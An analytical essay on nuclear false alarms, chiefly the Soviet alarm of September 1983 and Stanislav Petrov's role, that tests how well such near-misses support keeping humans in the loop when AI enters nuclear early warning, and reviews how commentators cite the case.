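# Nuclear near-misses as evidence about AI in nuclear warning: what the record can and cannot show

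## How nuclear warning works, and what the argument from near-misses claims

A nuclear near-miss, or close call, is an episode that someone describes as having nearly led to the use of nuclear weapons. How near it came is often disputed. Many near-misses began with a false alarm, a warning of attack when there was none. The most famous of these happened in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported American missiles in flight and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. People cite episodes like this to argue that, if nuclear forces use artificial intelligence, humans must stay in the chain between a warning and a launch, because a machine warned of attack, a person doubted it, and no war followed.

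*Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022), a study from the London institute Chatham House, supplies the historical half of that argument. It cites the institute's earlier finding that human judgment has frequently averted nuclear incidents, and it describes people as gatekeepers against future catastrophes. Judging the argument requires some knowledge of what the sensors detect, who receives their reports, and how soon anyone could fire.

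### From the sensor to the leader

A report of attack passes through a warning chain of sensors, computers, duty officers, command centres and leaders. The threat of intercontinental ballistic missiles, rockets that carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another in about 30 minutes, shaped this chain.

Two kinds of sensor watch for a missile attack. Satellites with infrared detectors pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch. The engines burn for only four to seven minutes, and the warheads then coast through space, giving the satellites little to detect. Ground radars detect the missiles themselves by bouncing radio waves off them, but only once the missiles have climbed above the radar's horizon, when a good part of the flight is over. Computers can use a radar track to work out how large the attack is and where the warheads will land. The American radars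 in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could give about 15 minutes' warning, according to The Space Review, and satellites could extend that to as much as 27.

Both kinds of sensor make mistakes. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) summarises a 2011 rulebook of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. A newer version may have replaced it, but it sets out the logic of the work. Operators first pick out a launch from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare or interference. They then decide whether the missile threatens anyone they must protect, and notify the command centres. Making a sensor more sensitive changes its rate of false reports, and according to the rulebook the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders accept more false reports in exchange for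 speed when warning of short-range missiles in a regional war, but want almost none when warning of an attack on North America.

The main American safeguard is dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must detect a threat before anyone believes a warning. Solar glare can look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector, but it does not affect radar, so a single natural cause will seldom fool both. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system generates an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. The alert then goes to places such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers compare it with other sources before reporting it to their superiors.

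*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute scenario for a Russian attack, which the table condenses. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who later became a critic of rapid launch.

| Minutes after launch | What happens on the American side |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the plume and send the data to several command centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
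| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity, and the Pentagon sends the order |
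| 20–27 | Crews check the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

In this scenario the president has about seven minutes to think, and radar confirmation arrives during that time. This seems inconsistent with the two-sensor rule as Saltini and colleagues describe it, since officers have by then spoken to the president based on satellite data alone. Perhaps the rule applies to the final assessment and not the first telephone call. The difference matters for any false alarm in which only one kind of sensor went wrong.

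### When a country would fire

The harm a false alarm can do depends on a country's launch posture, meaning the point in an attack at which it plans to fire back. Under launch on warning, it fires in response to sensor reports, before any warhead has landed. On Blair's timeline, that requires an order by about minute 20. Under deep second strike, a country absorbs the whole attack and retaliates with the forces that survive, so its leaders don't have to decide within the half hour.

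Launch under attack lies between these, but the term has caused confusion because it has two meanings. During the Cold War, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it exactly as they defined launch on warning, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington group that publishes declassified records. Russian specialists use it for a launch during the attack, but only after the first warheads have exploded. The two kinds of launch are a few minutes apart. Because a false alarm produces no explosions, a sensor error alone can start a war under the American definition but not under the Russian one.

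American officials argued over launch on warning from the start. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, thought in 1970 that it would make a Soviet strike on American missile silos look risky and unattractive. In 1979 William Odom, a White House adviser, wanted to cancel the option because he did not trust the warning systems to establish that the silos were under attack. An earlier study for the National Security Council noted that a president can recall bombers but not missiles. According to the National Security Archive, Ronald Reagan's directive on the subject ruled out relying irrevocably on launch on warning, but aimed to leave Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do. The posture therefore doesn't show what an American president would have done in any particular alarm.

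The Soviet side is harder to establish but matters more, because Petrov served there. The fullest account comes from Pavel Podvig of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, a research site. His *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) reports that a Soviet commission weighed the options around 1970, rejected launch on warning and chose deep second strike. One reason was that the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, like the American ones in Greenland, so its radars would detect incoming missiles late. Satellites could later provide a second check on the radars, but without adding much time to act.

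Podvig describes the resulting procedure. The early-warning system raises an alarm and grades it, for example as "a single target" or "a massive launch". Command centres above it evaluate the alarm, though the most serious grades may already have gone up automatically. If the General Staff accepts the alarm, a duty officer there sets up a conference call that probably has to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They can then issue what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This launches nothing, but it makes the command system physically able to carry a launch order, which it cannot do in peacetime. The General Staff then waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders can order a launch or decide against one.

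A reserve command post could take over if the leaders were dead. In the 1980s Soviet planners discussed letting that post fire automatically once sensors had confirmed both the explosions and the loss of the leaders. Western writers call this arrangement the Dead Hand. Podvig finds that the idea lacked support among top leaders and that the system never worked that way. In the same decade the Soviet Union began moving towards launch under attack, in the Russian sense, by hardening its missiles to fly out between explosions.

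Podvig calls the Soviet record fragmentary, and much of his account rests on interviews and memoirs. One important witness is Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet commission on military industry. In handwritten notes published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), he wrote that the launch order could come only after the first explosions. Podvig corrected his own account in response to these notes. A chapter in a 2001 book he edited, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, had listed launch on warning among the main Soviet options, which he now attributes to borrowed American vocabulary. Blair disagreed with the revised account and argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet practice as the sensors improved. Podvig grants that the Soviet system made a true launch on warning technically possible, though extremely risky.

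Russia's present posture is no clearer. Its 2020 doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes Russia as waiting for radar data before deciding, but able to decide before the first missile lands. Podvig suspects that such language is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

### The argument in four premises

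The argument from near-misses is usually told as a story, which makes its parts hard to inspect. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The alarm could have led to a launch.
2. A person's judgment stopped it.
3. A machine in that person's place would not have stopped it.
4. The case is typical of what people do when a warning is false.

The conclusion is that a person must keep the decisive role, a rule that specialists call having a human in the loop. The rule can mean that a human leader must order any launch, which American officials already accept. Saltini and colleagues report that the head of Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernising the system while human judgment remained the final authority. It can also mean that people must judge the warning before it reaches the leader, the level at which Petrov worked. This second requirement is contested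 because Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used at this level, combining data from many sensors to reduce false alarms and confirm real ones faster. They infer this from public statements, since much of the system is secret.

Whether the alarm could have led to a launch depends on disputed details, most of all the launch posture. A false alarm in 1983 could have led to a launch if Blair was right, but at most to a preliminary command if Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions. Podvig's *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006) traces the danger of a mistaken launch to two sources, wrong information from the warning system and human error in interpreting it, so even if Blair was right, the warning system is only one possible cause. Unal and colleagues set aside the debate over which cases were really close calls as not pertinent to their purpose of studying how people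 decide under uncertainty. That debate matters a great deal to the argument from near-misses, because someone can have averted a war only if the alarm could have led to one.

Selective retelling most weakens the claim that a person's judgment stopped the alarm, because popular accounts tend to follow one individual through one decision and leave out the rest of the chain. An undated post by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project lists at least three layers of assessment above the satellite centre where Petrov worked, each staffed by people who could have rejected the alarm. This does not make his judgment any worse, but the outcome may not have depended on it. It is also possible that a second sensor or a procedure, rather than anyone's doubt, stopped a given alarm.

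The third premise, about what a machine would have done, is an untested counterfactual. It also confuses two machines. The one that raised the alarm was a detector with one kind of input. A machine in the officer's place would have to weigh the detector's report against everything else available, such as what the radars show and whether the reported attack makes sense. A program with the same evidence might have reached his answer, or it might have confidently passed the alarm upwards. The episode cannot settle this, since no such program was there. Defenders of the argument can reply that a person brings something a program's designers would not have thought to include. That is a serious point, but it is a general claim about people and programs, and it needs evidence from more than one night.

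### Bombers, denominators and selection

The remaining premise, that the case is typical, is hard to check because we don't know how many comparable events there have been, including unreported ones. A story about bombers in the Second World War shows why the missing cases matter. Analysts found that aircraft returning from missions were damaged mostly on the wings and tail, which suggested reinforcing those parts. As the mathematics magazine *Plus* tells it, the statistician Abraham Wald noticed that the analysts had seen only the planes that returned. Aircraft hit elsewhere, such as in the engines, had crashed, so the armour should go where the survivors were undamaged. Wald did work on this problem in 1943, but later storytellers may have embellished the scene in which he corrects the military. The American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* documents the story's popularity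 online.

The denominator in that story is every plane that took off. The analysts' mistake came from a selection effect, a distortion that arises when a case's chance of being noticed depends on how it turned out or how good a story it makes. Both can distort the record of near-misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that books retell five false alarms and that a person recognized the error in all five. Now suppose that the archives hold twenty more, and that in ten of these the officer on duty believed the warning until a second sensor cleared it. People's success rate falls from five out of five to fifteen out of twenty-five. The famous cases could instead understate how reliably people catch errors, if the hidden alarms were ones that officers dismissed in seconds and never thought worth writing about in a memoir.

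There is good reason to think that many close calls remain hidden. In *Historical Case Study*, a chapter on assessing the risk of nuclear use, Bennett observes that governments and militaries have strong incentives to conceal close calls and everything connected with them. Most known cases are American, which he attributes partly to the United States having declassified more documents than any other state. Researchers know least about Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Bennett treats the public list as a lower bound on the number of close calls. The list can show that close calls happen, but not what share of them human judgment resolved.

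Survivorship bias, the selection effect in the bomber story, bears on the whole record and on all four premises. It arises when only the cases that ended without disaster leave people to report them. If an officer had believed a false alarm and his leaders had fired on it, there might be no historians to list the episode beside Petrov's. The record would therefore contain no such failure whether people judge warnings very well or have only been lucky. Some researchers go further and argue that observers will systematically underestimate the chance of a catastrophe that would have removed them, an effect they call the anthropic shadow.

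## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983: what is documented and what is disputed

The most famous nuclear false alarm sounded in a Soviet bunker on 26 September 1983. Researchers have almost no Soviet documents about it, and most of the story comes from four sources.

Yuri Votintsev, the general who commanded the Soviet missile defence units, made the alarm public in the 1990s. Podvig cites memoirs that a Russian military history journal printed in 1993, although other writers date the disclosure to 1998. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, kept quiet for ten years and then gave many interviews before he died in 2017. The American journalist David Hoffman interviewed him in 2006 for *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the arms race. In a technical analysis, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out where the satellite and the sun were that night and what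 the sensors could have picked up.

These sources overlap a good deal. Hoffman relies on Petrov for what happened inside the bunker. Podvig, now the main sceptic about how close the world came to war, co-wrote the 2000 article and helped Hoffman prepare material for the book. The article called the incident "all but disastrous", while Podvig's 2025 paper calls its danger "somewhat exaggerated". He still sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account of the night, but he has doubts about the launch procedure above Petrov's level, which the 2000 article described as unclear.

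### The night at Serpukhov-15

Serpukhov-15 was a closed military settlement south-west of Moscow. Its bunker held the command centre for the Oko ("Eye") satellites, which watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union had been developing Oko since the early 1970s and formally accepted it for service in December 1982, nine months before the false alarm. According to a 2022 Chatham House study, 12 of the satellites had already failed. Podvig counts seven in working order that night, while Forden and colleagues counted nine. The difference matters little because the satellites took turns watching the United States, and Cosmos 1382 was on watch at the time.

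Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and engineer. According to Chatham House, he was covering for a sick colleague. TIME, which telephoned him in 2015, reported that he had helped design and install the facility. He had also recently spent several weeks debugging its main computer. His centre was responsible for validating satellite warnings before they went to the main early-warning command centre.

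Petrov told Hoffman, and later the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), that shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer also rated the reliability of its detection. Petrov told the BBC the rating was "highest", and Chatham House reports that it appeared as a figure 3 on his console. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) follows Hoffman and gives it as "high reliability". These are probably different translations of one reading.

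The system then reported four more launches, and the display changed from "launch" to a warning of a missile attack. Petrov told the BBC that the second siren came a minute after the first. Podvig, drawing on Hoffman's book and his interview with Petrov, puts the cluster of launches a few minutes after the first one. Nobody has published a log that would settle the timing.

A computer program had raised the alarm, but the crew could also look at the raw picture from the satellite's sensors. Podvig writes that they checked the equipment and the software, found no fault, then looked at the picture and saw no launch. Chatham House instead reports that poor weather prevented visual confirmation and that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning. Matching readings are hard to reconcile with the accepted explanation that the error depended on one satellite's angle of view. Either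 the error came from software the satellites shared, or the detail about matching readings was garbled in retelling.

Petrov then telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. He told the BBC he knew he had been right when, 23 minutes later, nothing had exploded.

Petrov gave several reasons for his decision over the years. Podvig lists three: a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, the United States would not start a war with only a few missiles, and the new system was known to give false alarms. Petrov gave the BBC another reason, based on his engineering knowledge. A detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer would display it the way he saw it, and he wasn't sure a real target could pass them all under those circumstances. The high reliability grade therefore made him more suspicious, though it might have reassured someone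 who didn't know the system.

### Sunlight, cloud and a disputed date

Forden and colleagues attribute the false launch detections to the satellites' viewing geometry. The Oko satellites viewed American missile fields at a very low angle, near the edge of the Earth as seen from orbit. This was a sensible way to keep daylight out of the sensors, because sunlight reflected off the ground or clouds had to cross a long stretch of air, which absorbed most of it.

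On the night of the alarm, Cosmos 1382 was close to the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. The three authors calculated that the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base (the main missile field in Montana) and the sun were in a straight line, in that order, when the siren went off. If there was high cloud over Malmstrom, the reflected light had much less air to cross. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the angles allowed them to act as mirrors and send a concentrated beam into the sensors. As the light caught one cloud after another, the computer would have counted a new launch each time.

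They call this a guess, and they had no record showing that the clouds were there. In support, they note that in 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, so that it always had a second angle on the same fields. Podvig describes a Soviet finding that partly agrees. According to Votintsev, a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister concluded that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting. Both explanations may be right, since the glare could have produced the signal and the software could have failed to reject it.

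A semi-official Russian history of the country's space and missile defences, published in 2003, places the episode in July 1983. In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig suggests that this may be an error. The mirror effect requires the sun to be where it is near the equinox, so a July alarm would need another cause. This is only modest evidence for September, because Forden and colleagues started from the September date and checked whether the sun's position fitted it. The discrepancy doesn't change how dangerous the alarm was, but a two-month disagreement between one of the few Russian histories of these forces and all other accounts shows how loose the record is.

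### Whether the alarm needed Petrov to reach Moscow

In the popular version, Petrov stopped the warning by keeping it to himself. *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, a short entry by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, describes him as deciding not to report to his superiors. The broadcaster i24NEWS reported that the warning never reached senior command.

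In Podvig's account, by contrast, the computer sent the alarm automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army. The alarm appears to have continued up the whole chain to the central command post of the General Staff, which ran the Soviet armed forces. Petrov's assessment then followed it up the same chain. In 2000, Forden and colleagues had called automatic transmission only a possibility, but they gave a good reason to believe it. Petrov recalled his superiors calling him for more information, which they would hardly have done if they had not seen the alarm.

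*Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on GlobalSecurity.org, counters that only the satellite part of the warning system misfired and that no false warning went out to the command points that were supposed to receive one. The entry cites no source for this. The claim could still be partly true if the early-warning headquarters received the satellite data but never issued a warning on behalf of the whole system. It would then contradict only Podvig's further claim that the alarm reached the General Staff, which he qualifies with "it appears".

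The alarm very probably left the bunker without any action by Petrov. Podvig adds that alarms reached the General Staff's post fairly regularly, including one from a radar site in 1978. If he is right, Petrov could not have prevented a war by keeping silent, because his superiors were already looking at the alarm, but he did tell them that it was false.

### Whether he broke a rule

The BBC writes that Petrov decided not to report the launches, and that this breached his instructions and was a dereliction of duty. Later in the same article, it says he called headquarters to report a malfunction. Both statements can be true only if the first means that he did not report the launches as a real attack.

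Sources differ on whether Petrov broke an instruction. According to the BBC, protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's readout, and the other observers he could consult were only a support service. No rule limited how long he could think. On that account, he may have broken an instruction to trust the computer. But Forden and colleagues describe his centre's task as validating the satellites' warnings, which implies that he could reject them. Podvig told Korducki that there were established procedures for verifying alerts. He also thinks Petrov's decision took courage, because the designers were proud that computers made the assessment and a subordinate was insisting that the computers were wrong.

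Petrov does not appear to have been punished for disobedience. He told the BBC that he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, but not for his decision. Forden and colleagues record his belief that the investigators were looking for a scapegoat, because blaming him was easier than admitting that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. Chatham House quotes him saying in 2004 that he got no medal because somebody else would then have had to take the blame, above all the scientists who built the system. Votintsev wrote that the command had noted Petrov's correct actions. Podvig mentions that the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the chief designer, so the system got at least some of the blame. When TIME called, Petrov dismissed the talk of heroism and said he had only been doing his job.

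### Before the radars, and at fifty-fifty

Many accounts say Petrov judged the alarm false partly because ground radars detected no missiles. Physics Today describes the radars as more reliable than the satellites and reports that they showed nothing unusual. But the same passage notes that the radars would have taken minutes longer to detect missiles, so it is doubtful that Petrov had this evidence when he made his decision.

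The Soviet warning radars stood around the edge of the country, so missiles would have risen above their horizon late. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars would have given at most 15 minutes of warning, about half the flight time. Even in a real attack, they would have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. If Petrov telephoned within a few minutes of the siren, the lack of radar detections could not have helped him judge whether the alarm was false.

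The BBC reports that Petrov consulted a group of "satellite radar operators" before he called, and that they had registered no missiles. The article also describes these people as watching America's missile forces, which the radars around the Soviet border could not do. They were more likely the staff who examined the satellite picture. That would match Podvig's version, which mentions missing visual confirmation but not radar. Petrov most probably looked for visual confirmation, found none, and made his call before radars could have contradicted him. No source gives the interval between the siren and the call, so this order is an inference.

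Petrov's decision was more of a personal judgment because he made it without data from a second kind of sensor. It was also less necessary, because such a sensor would have reported within about 15 minutes and shown no incoming missiles.

Petrov told the BBC that the odds of a real attack had been 50-50 and that he was never certain. A 2015 interview in the Times of Israel, *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, gives the same figure in its headline. Those odds seem strangely high given his reasons for doubting the alarm. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chance of an American surprise attack on any given night was one in 100,000, that one such attack in 100 would open with only five missiles, and that the new satellites produced a false report like this one on one night in 1,000. The report would then be 10,000 times more likely to be a false alarm than an attack. With the other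 two numbers unchanged, the odds would be even only if an American surprise attack were expected once every ten nights.

The figure may reflect how the moment felt, or age and retelling may have rounded it off. If he meant it literally, his call looks less like insight than like a sound choice under uncertainty by someone who dreaded being responsible for a war. Petrov's best reasons didn't depend on anything that only he could see, so any officer in the chain who knew American strategy and the satellites' reputation could have reached the same conclusion.

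### The officers above him

Podvig counts at least three layers of assessment above Petrov, in the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the General Staff could have taken the alarm to the country's leaders. The early-warning army operated both the satellites and the warning radars, through separate divisions, so its command centre was the lowest level that could compare their data. In his post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig writes that someone in this chain would certainly have recognized the alarm as false. In his 2025 paper he writes "likely", which is easier to defend.

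Petrov told the BBC that if he had sent a report of an attack up the chain, nobody would have said a word against it. He also believed that another officer on his shift would have raised the alarm, because Petrov was the only one with a civilian education and his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey. Chatham House takes a similar view and quotes Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, as saying that Petrov's training had not conditioned him to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment.

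These claims about his colleagues come mostly from Petrov, and nobody has interviewed the colleagues. "Civilian" is also a loose description of his background, since he graduated from a military engineering academy in Kyiv in 1972. Podvig writes that Soviet operators widely regarded the warning systems as unreliable and interpreted odd signals accordingly. He also describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent an alert order to about thirty missile command centres. Staff at all but one recognized the mistake. This suggests that Petrov's kind of scepticism was fairly common in the Soviet forces, although ignoring a strange order is a different task from judging a satellite's detection.

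The three layers may not have been independent checks, because each centre received the assessment from below and added its own. If Petrov had confirmed the launches, the officers above him would have had a top reliability grade, a specialist's endorsement, and no radar data for several more minutes, and some might have deferred to his assessment. Three weeks earlier, a different chain of Soviet controllers had failed to identify an intruding aircraft as a South Korean airliner and ordered a fighter pilot to shoot it down, killing 269 people. Podvig's "certain" is therefore too strong, though radar or a sceptical superior would still probably have caught the error.

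### The preliminary command

Podvig's main objection is that the Soviet Union would not have fired even if every one of those officers had believed the alarm, because its procedure required evidence that a false alarm cannot produce.

Under the procedure described in the previous section, the leaders on the conference call could at most have sent the preliminary command, using portable terminals known in the West as nuclear suitcases. Podvig notes that because this command launches nothing, the threshold for sending it was not especially high, and frightened leaders might well have sent it. The General Staff would then have waited for explosions on Soviet soil. No missiles were coming, so after about half an hour without explosions everyone would have known that the alarm was false.

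According to Podvig, several features of Soviet planning made waiting tolerable. The leaders were under no pressure to use their missiles before losing them, because planners expected to lose most of the missiles and had designed the retaliation around what was left. In one Soviet document, planners assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Gennady Khromov, the military-industry official, told Podvig in an interview that the leaders might not have responded to a single missile, or even a single explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. An alarm of five missiles was far smaller than the massive strike the system was designed to answer. Soviet planning had begun to move towards launch under attack by 1983, but it still involved waiting for explosions before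 retaliating.

If all this is correct, the alarm could have produced a preliminary command at worst. That command would have made the system ready to carry a launch order, and would have authorised a reserve command post to give one if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. A false alarm could not have met those conditions, but the preliminary command would still have removed a barrier against a second mistake, in a year when the leaders were nervous.

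The objection is limited because it describes a procedure that nobody ever tested with a Soviet leader who believed missiles were in the air and whose equipment, as Podvig grants, allowed a launch on warning. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, but the Soviet record is sparse, so this lack of evidence is weaker support for the objection than it would be in an American archive.

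On 19 January 2006, when Petrov received an honour at the United Nations in New York, Russia's mission to the UN issued a press release arguing that one person could not have started or prevented a nuclear war. It said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons, or even considered it, on the basis of a single source, and that ground radars, satellites and intelligence reports would have had to confirm one another. Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, a page on a website that celebrates Petrov, reproduces the press release and argues against it.

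This supports Podvig up to a point. A government has an interest in presenting its arsenal as safe, and the mission was writing 23 years after the event. The mission also claimed less than Podvig does, because it didn't mention waiting for explosions in its press release. A country could require several sensors to agree and still launch on warning, before any warhead landed. Even so, requiring several sensors to agree would have been enough to stop an alarm that came from the satellites alone.

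### A frightened leadership

The case against Podvig begins with the fears of the people who would have been on that call. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB before he became Soviet leader, said the agency's main objective from 1981 was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Other documents in the release contain Politburo-level warnings about the danger of war from NATO exercises in the autumn of 1983. The archive concludes that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike, "to varying degrees".

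*A Cold War Conundrum*, a study by the CIA historian Fischer, traces RYAN, the intelligence programme that grew out of this fear. The programme instructed Soviet officers abroad to collect signs of a coming surprise attack. Bright Star Sound quotes Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain. He said he had never met a colleague who believed that the United States would strike first, but they all reported the signs because they were afraid to say what they thought. Soviet leaders therefore kept receiving alarming reports from officers who did not believe them.

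In an interview that Bright Star Sound reproduces, Blair described the whole Soviet system as "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it". He thought that Petrov's alarm could not have come at a more dangerous time, and he cited the destruction of the Korean airliner as his best evidence that the country was prone to accidents. He also believed that Soviet strategy was to fire as soon as possible once there were indications of an attack. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB chief of foreign counter-intelligence who knew Andropov well, feared that the leaders might conclude that the Americans were about to attack and decide to strike first.

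Evidence of fear doesn't show what the procedure allowed. A leader can be terrified and still be unable to launch until he has sent the preliminary command, and even then the generals around him may plan to wait. Blair's claim that Soviet strategy was to fire early directly contradicts Podvig, and the previous section left that dispute open. Podvig's account is more detailed and has the testimony of people who worked on the system, such as Khromov. Kalugin's worry is harder to answer with procedure, because a leader who decides to strike first isn't waiting for confirmation. Podvig replies in general terms that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike against American strategic forces. That makes such a decision irrational, which is only partly reassuring.

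A Chatham House chapter mixes the two views. It states that the alarm could "very easily" have ended in nuclear war, but later reports that the Soviet posture is believed to have been launch under attack and that the danger Petrov averted was a possible preliminary command. A preliminary command is a very different level of danger from nuclear war. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is more careful. It says Soviet leaders would presumably have wanted more than one source before they fired, but would also have assumed that they had only minutes.

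Podvig is certain that somebody would have recognized the alarm as false, but in the same post he writes that "we simply don't know" what would have followed if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack. He adds that Petrov didn't know either. The two statements are consistent if the first is about a launch and the second is about everything short of one, such as a higher alert, a preliminary command, or a decision by a sick and suspicious leader that nobody had planned for. On the available evidence, a Soviet launch that night was very unlikely whatever Petrov did, and his call made it less likely still, though nobody can say by how much.

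The table compares the popular version of each detail with the best evidence. Premise 1 is that the alarm could have led to a launch, and premise 2 is that a person's judgment stopped it.

| Detail | Popular version | Best evidence | Effect on premises 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Petrov kept the warning from his superiors (NTI, i24NEWS) | The alarm went up automatically, probably as far as the General Staff, and he telephoned to call it false (Podvig) | Weakens 2: his silence would have blocked nothing, though his assessment helped |
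| Orders | He disobeyed them | He may have overridden an instruction to follow the computer; his reprimand was for the logbook (BBC) | Little effect on either |
| Radar | Silent radars confirmed his doubts | Radars could not have detected missiles for about the first 15 minutes (Forden and colleagues) | Mixed for 2: he judged without them, but they would soon have cleared the alarm |
| Certainty | He knew that the alarm was false | He remembered the odds as 50-50 (BBC, The Times of Israel) | Weakens 2 as proof of insight; the call was still correct |
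| Chain of command | He alone stood between the alarm and a war | At least three more centres would have assessed it (Russian Nuclear Forces Project) | Weakens 2, less so if those officers would have deferred to him |
| Launch rule | Moscow would have retaliated on a warning | At most a preliminary command, then a wait for explosions (Podvig); Blair disagreed | Greatly weakens 1 if Podvig is right |
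| Soviet fear | The leaders were ready to fire | Senior figures feared a first strike to varying degrees (National Security Archive); no sign that the General Staff considered acting (Podvig) | Keeps 1 from falling to zero |
| Cause | Sunlight reflecting off high cloud | A well-supported guess (Forden and colleagues), consistent with a Soviet finding about lighting and software | None |
| Date | 26 September 1983 | One semi-official history gives July; the position of the sun favours September | None |

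## How the 1983 alarm is used in the debate about AI

Most people who cite Petrov in arguments about AI tell the popular version of the night and leave out the disputes about what happened. But they draw different conclusions, and later writers tend to claim more about machines than earlier ones did.

### The citations, from 2017 to 2026

Elsa Kania, an analyst of military technology, drew on the 1983 alarm in a November 2017 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article's opening appears on a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) page, *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017). She describes Petrov's call as "based on a guess and gut instinct", and writes that the outcome could have been thermonuclear war had the officer in his place been one "who simply trusted the early warning system". She is comparing Petrov with another person who fails,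 not with a machine. Her lesson for armies that bring AI into intelligence and command is that errors in complex systems are probably inevitable, so relying on such systems is risky.

In *Army of None* (2018), a book about autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre asks what a machine would have done in Petrov's place. He answers that it would have done "whatever it was programmed to do", without understanding the consequences. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how the machine would have been programmed, and so whether it would have endorsed the alarm. Scharre also writes as if Petrov might have told Soviet command to fire, but Petrov's job was to say whether a warning was real.

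In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen use the 1983 alarm to argue against a popular remedy, having a person watch a system and step in if needed, without approving each action. They credit Petrov with understanding the limits of machine analysis but doubt that a supervisor could repeat what he did ("would someone today be able to do the same?"). They argue that no single person understands the whole of a modern system, that people who watch a mostly autonomous machine get bored, and that as automation spreads they lose the skills they would need to question it.

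Some who cite the 1983 alarm also contrast the 30 minutes they say Petrov had with the milliseconds in which today's systems decide. This part of the argument is weaker, because 30 minutes is roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, which faster computers haven't shortened. The 1983 computer was also much faster than Petrov. A fast program leaves people less time only if someone lets it act on its own output, or if commanders use the time it saves for something other than thinking.

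*How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a commentary from Brookings, another Washington think tank, goes further. It imagines an AI with the authority to launch in three Cold War crises, including the false alarm of September 1983, and argues that an AI trained on the doctrine of the day might have started a nuclear war in all three. The commentary is inconsistent on Petrov's case. It first says it is "anyone's guess" whether an AI would have reached his conclusion, but later states that "a different officer, or an AI-directed control center, would likely have assessed" the five missiles as a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership. It also concedes that a very good AI might have chosen restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people would have.

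By September 2026 the Petrov story had become a standard way to introduce the subject. Arab News opened an article on military AI with it shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the technology. In the article's account, Petrov "broke protocol" and prevented a retaliatory strike, but the evidence for both claims is doubtful.

The most prominent use of the alarm came on 1 October 2026, when Vladimir Putin spoke at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian forum on international affairs. *Путин рассказал, как советский ракетчик предотвратил начало ядерной войны в 1983 году*, a report in the newspaper Взгляд that credits the presidential website, quotes the main passage. Putin described the signal of five American missiles and the experienced officer who suspected a malfunction. "Any algorithm", he said, would have classified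 the signal as an unambiguous reason for an *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, usually translated as launch on warning. With an AI in the officer's place, he said, everything "could have turned out quite differently", and he called the example very convincing.

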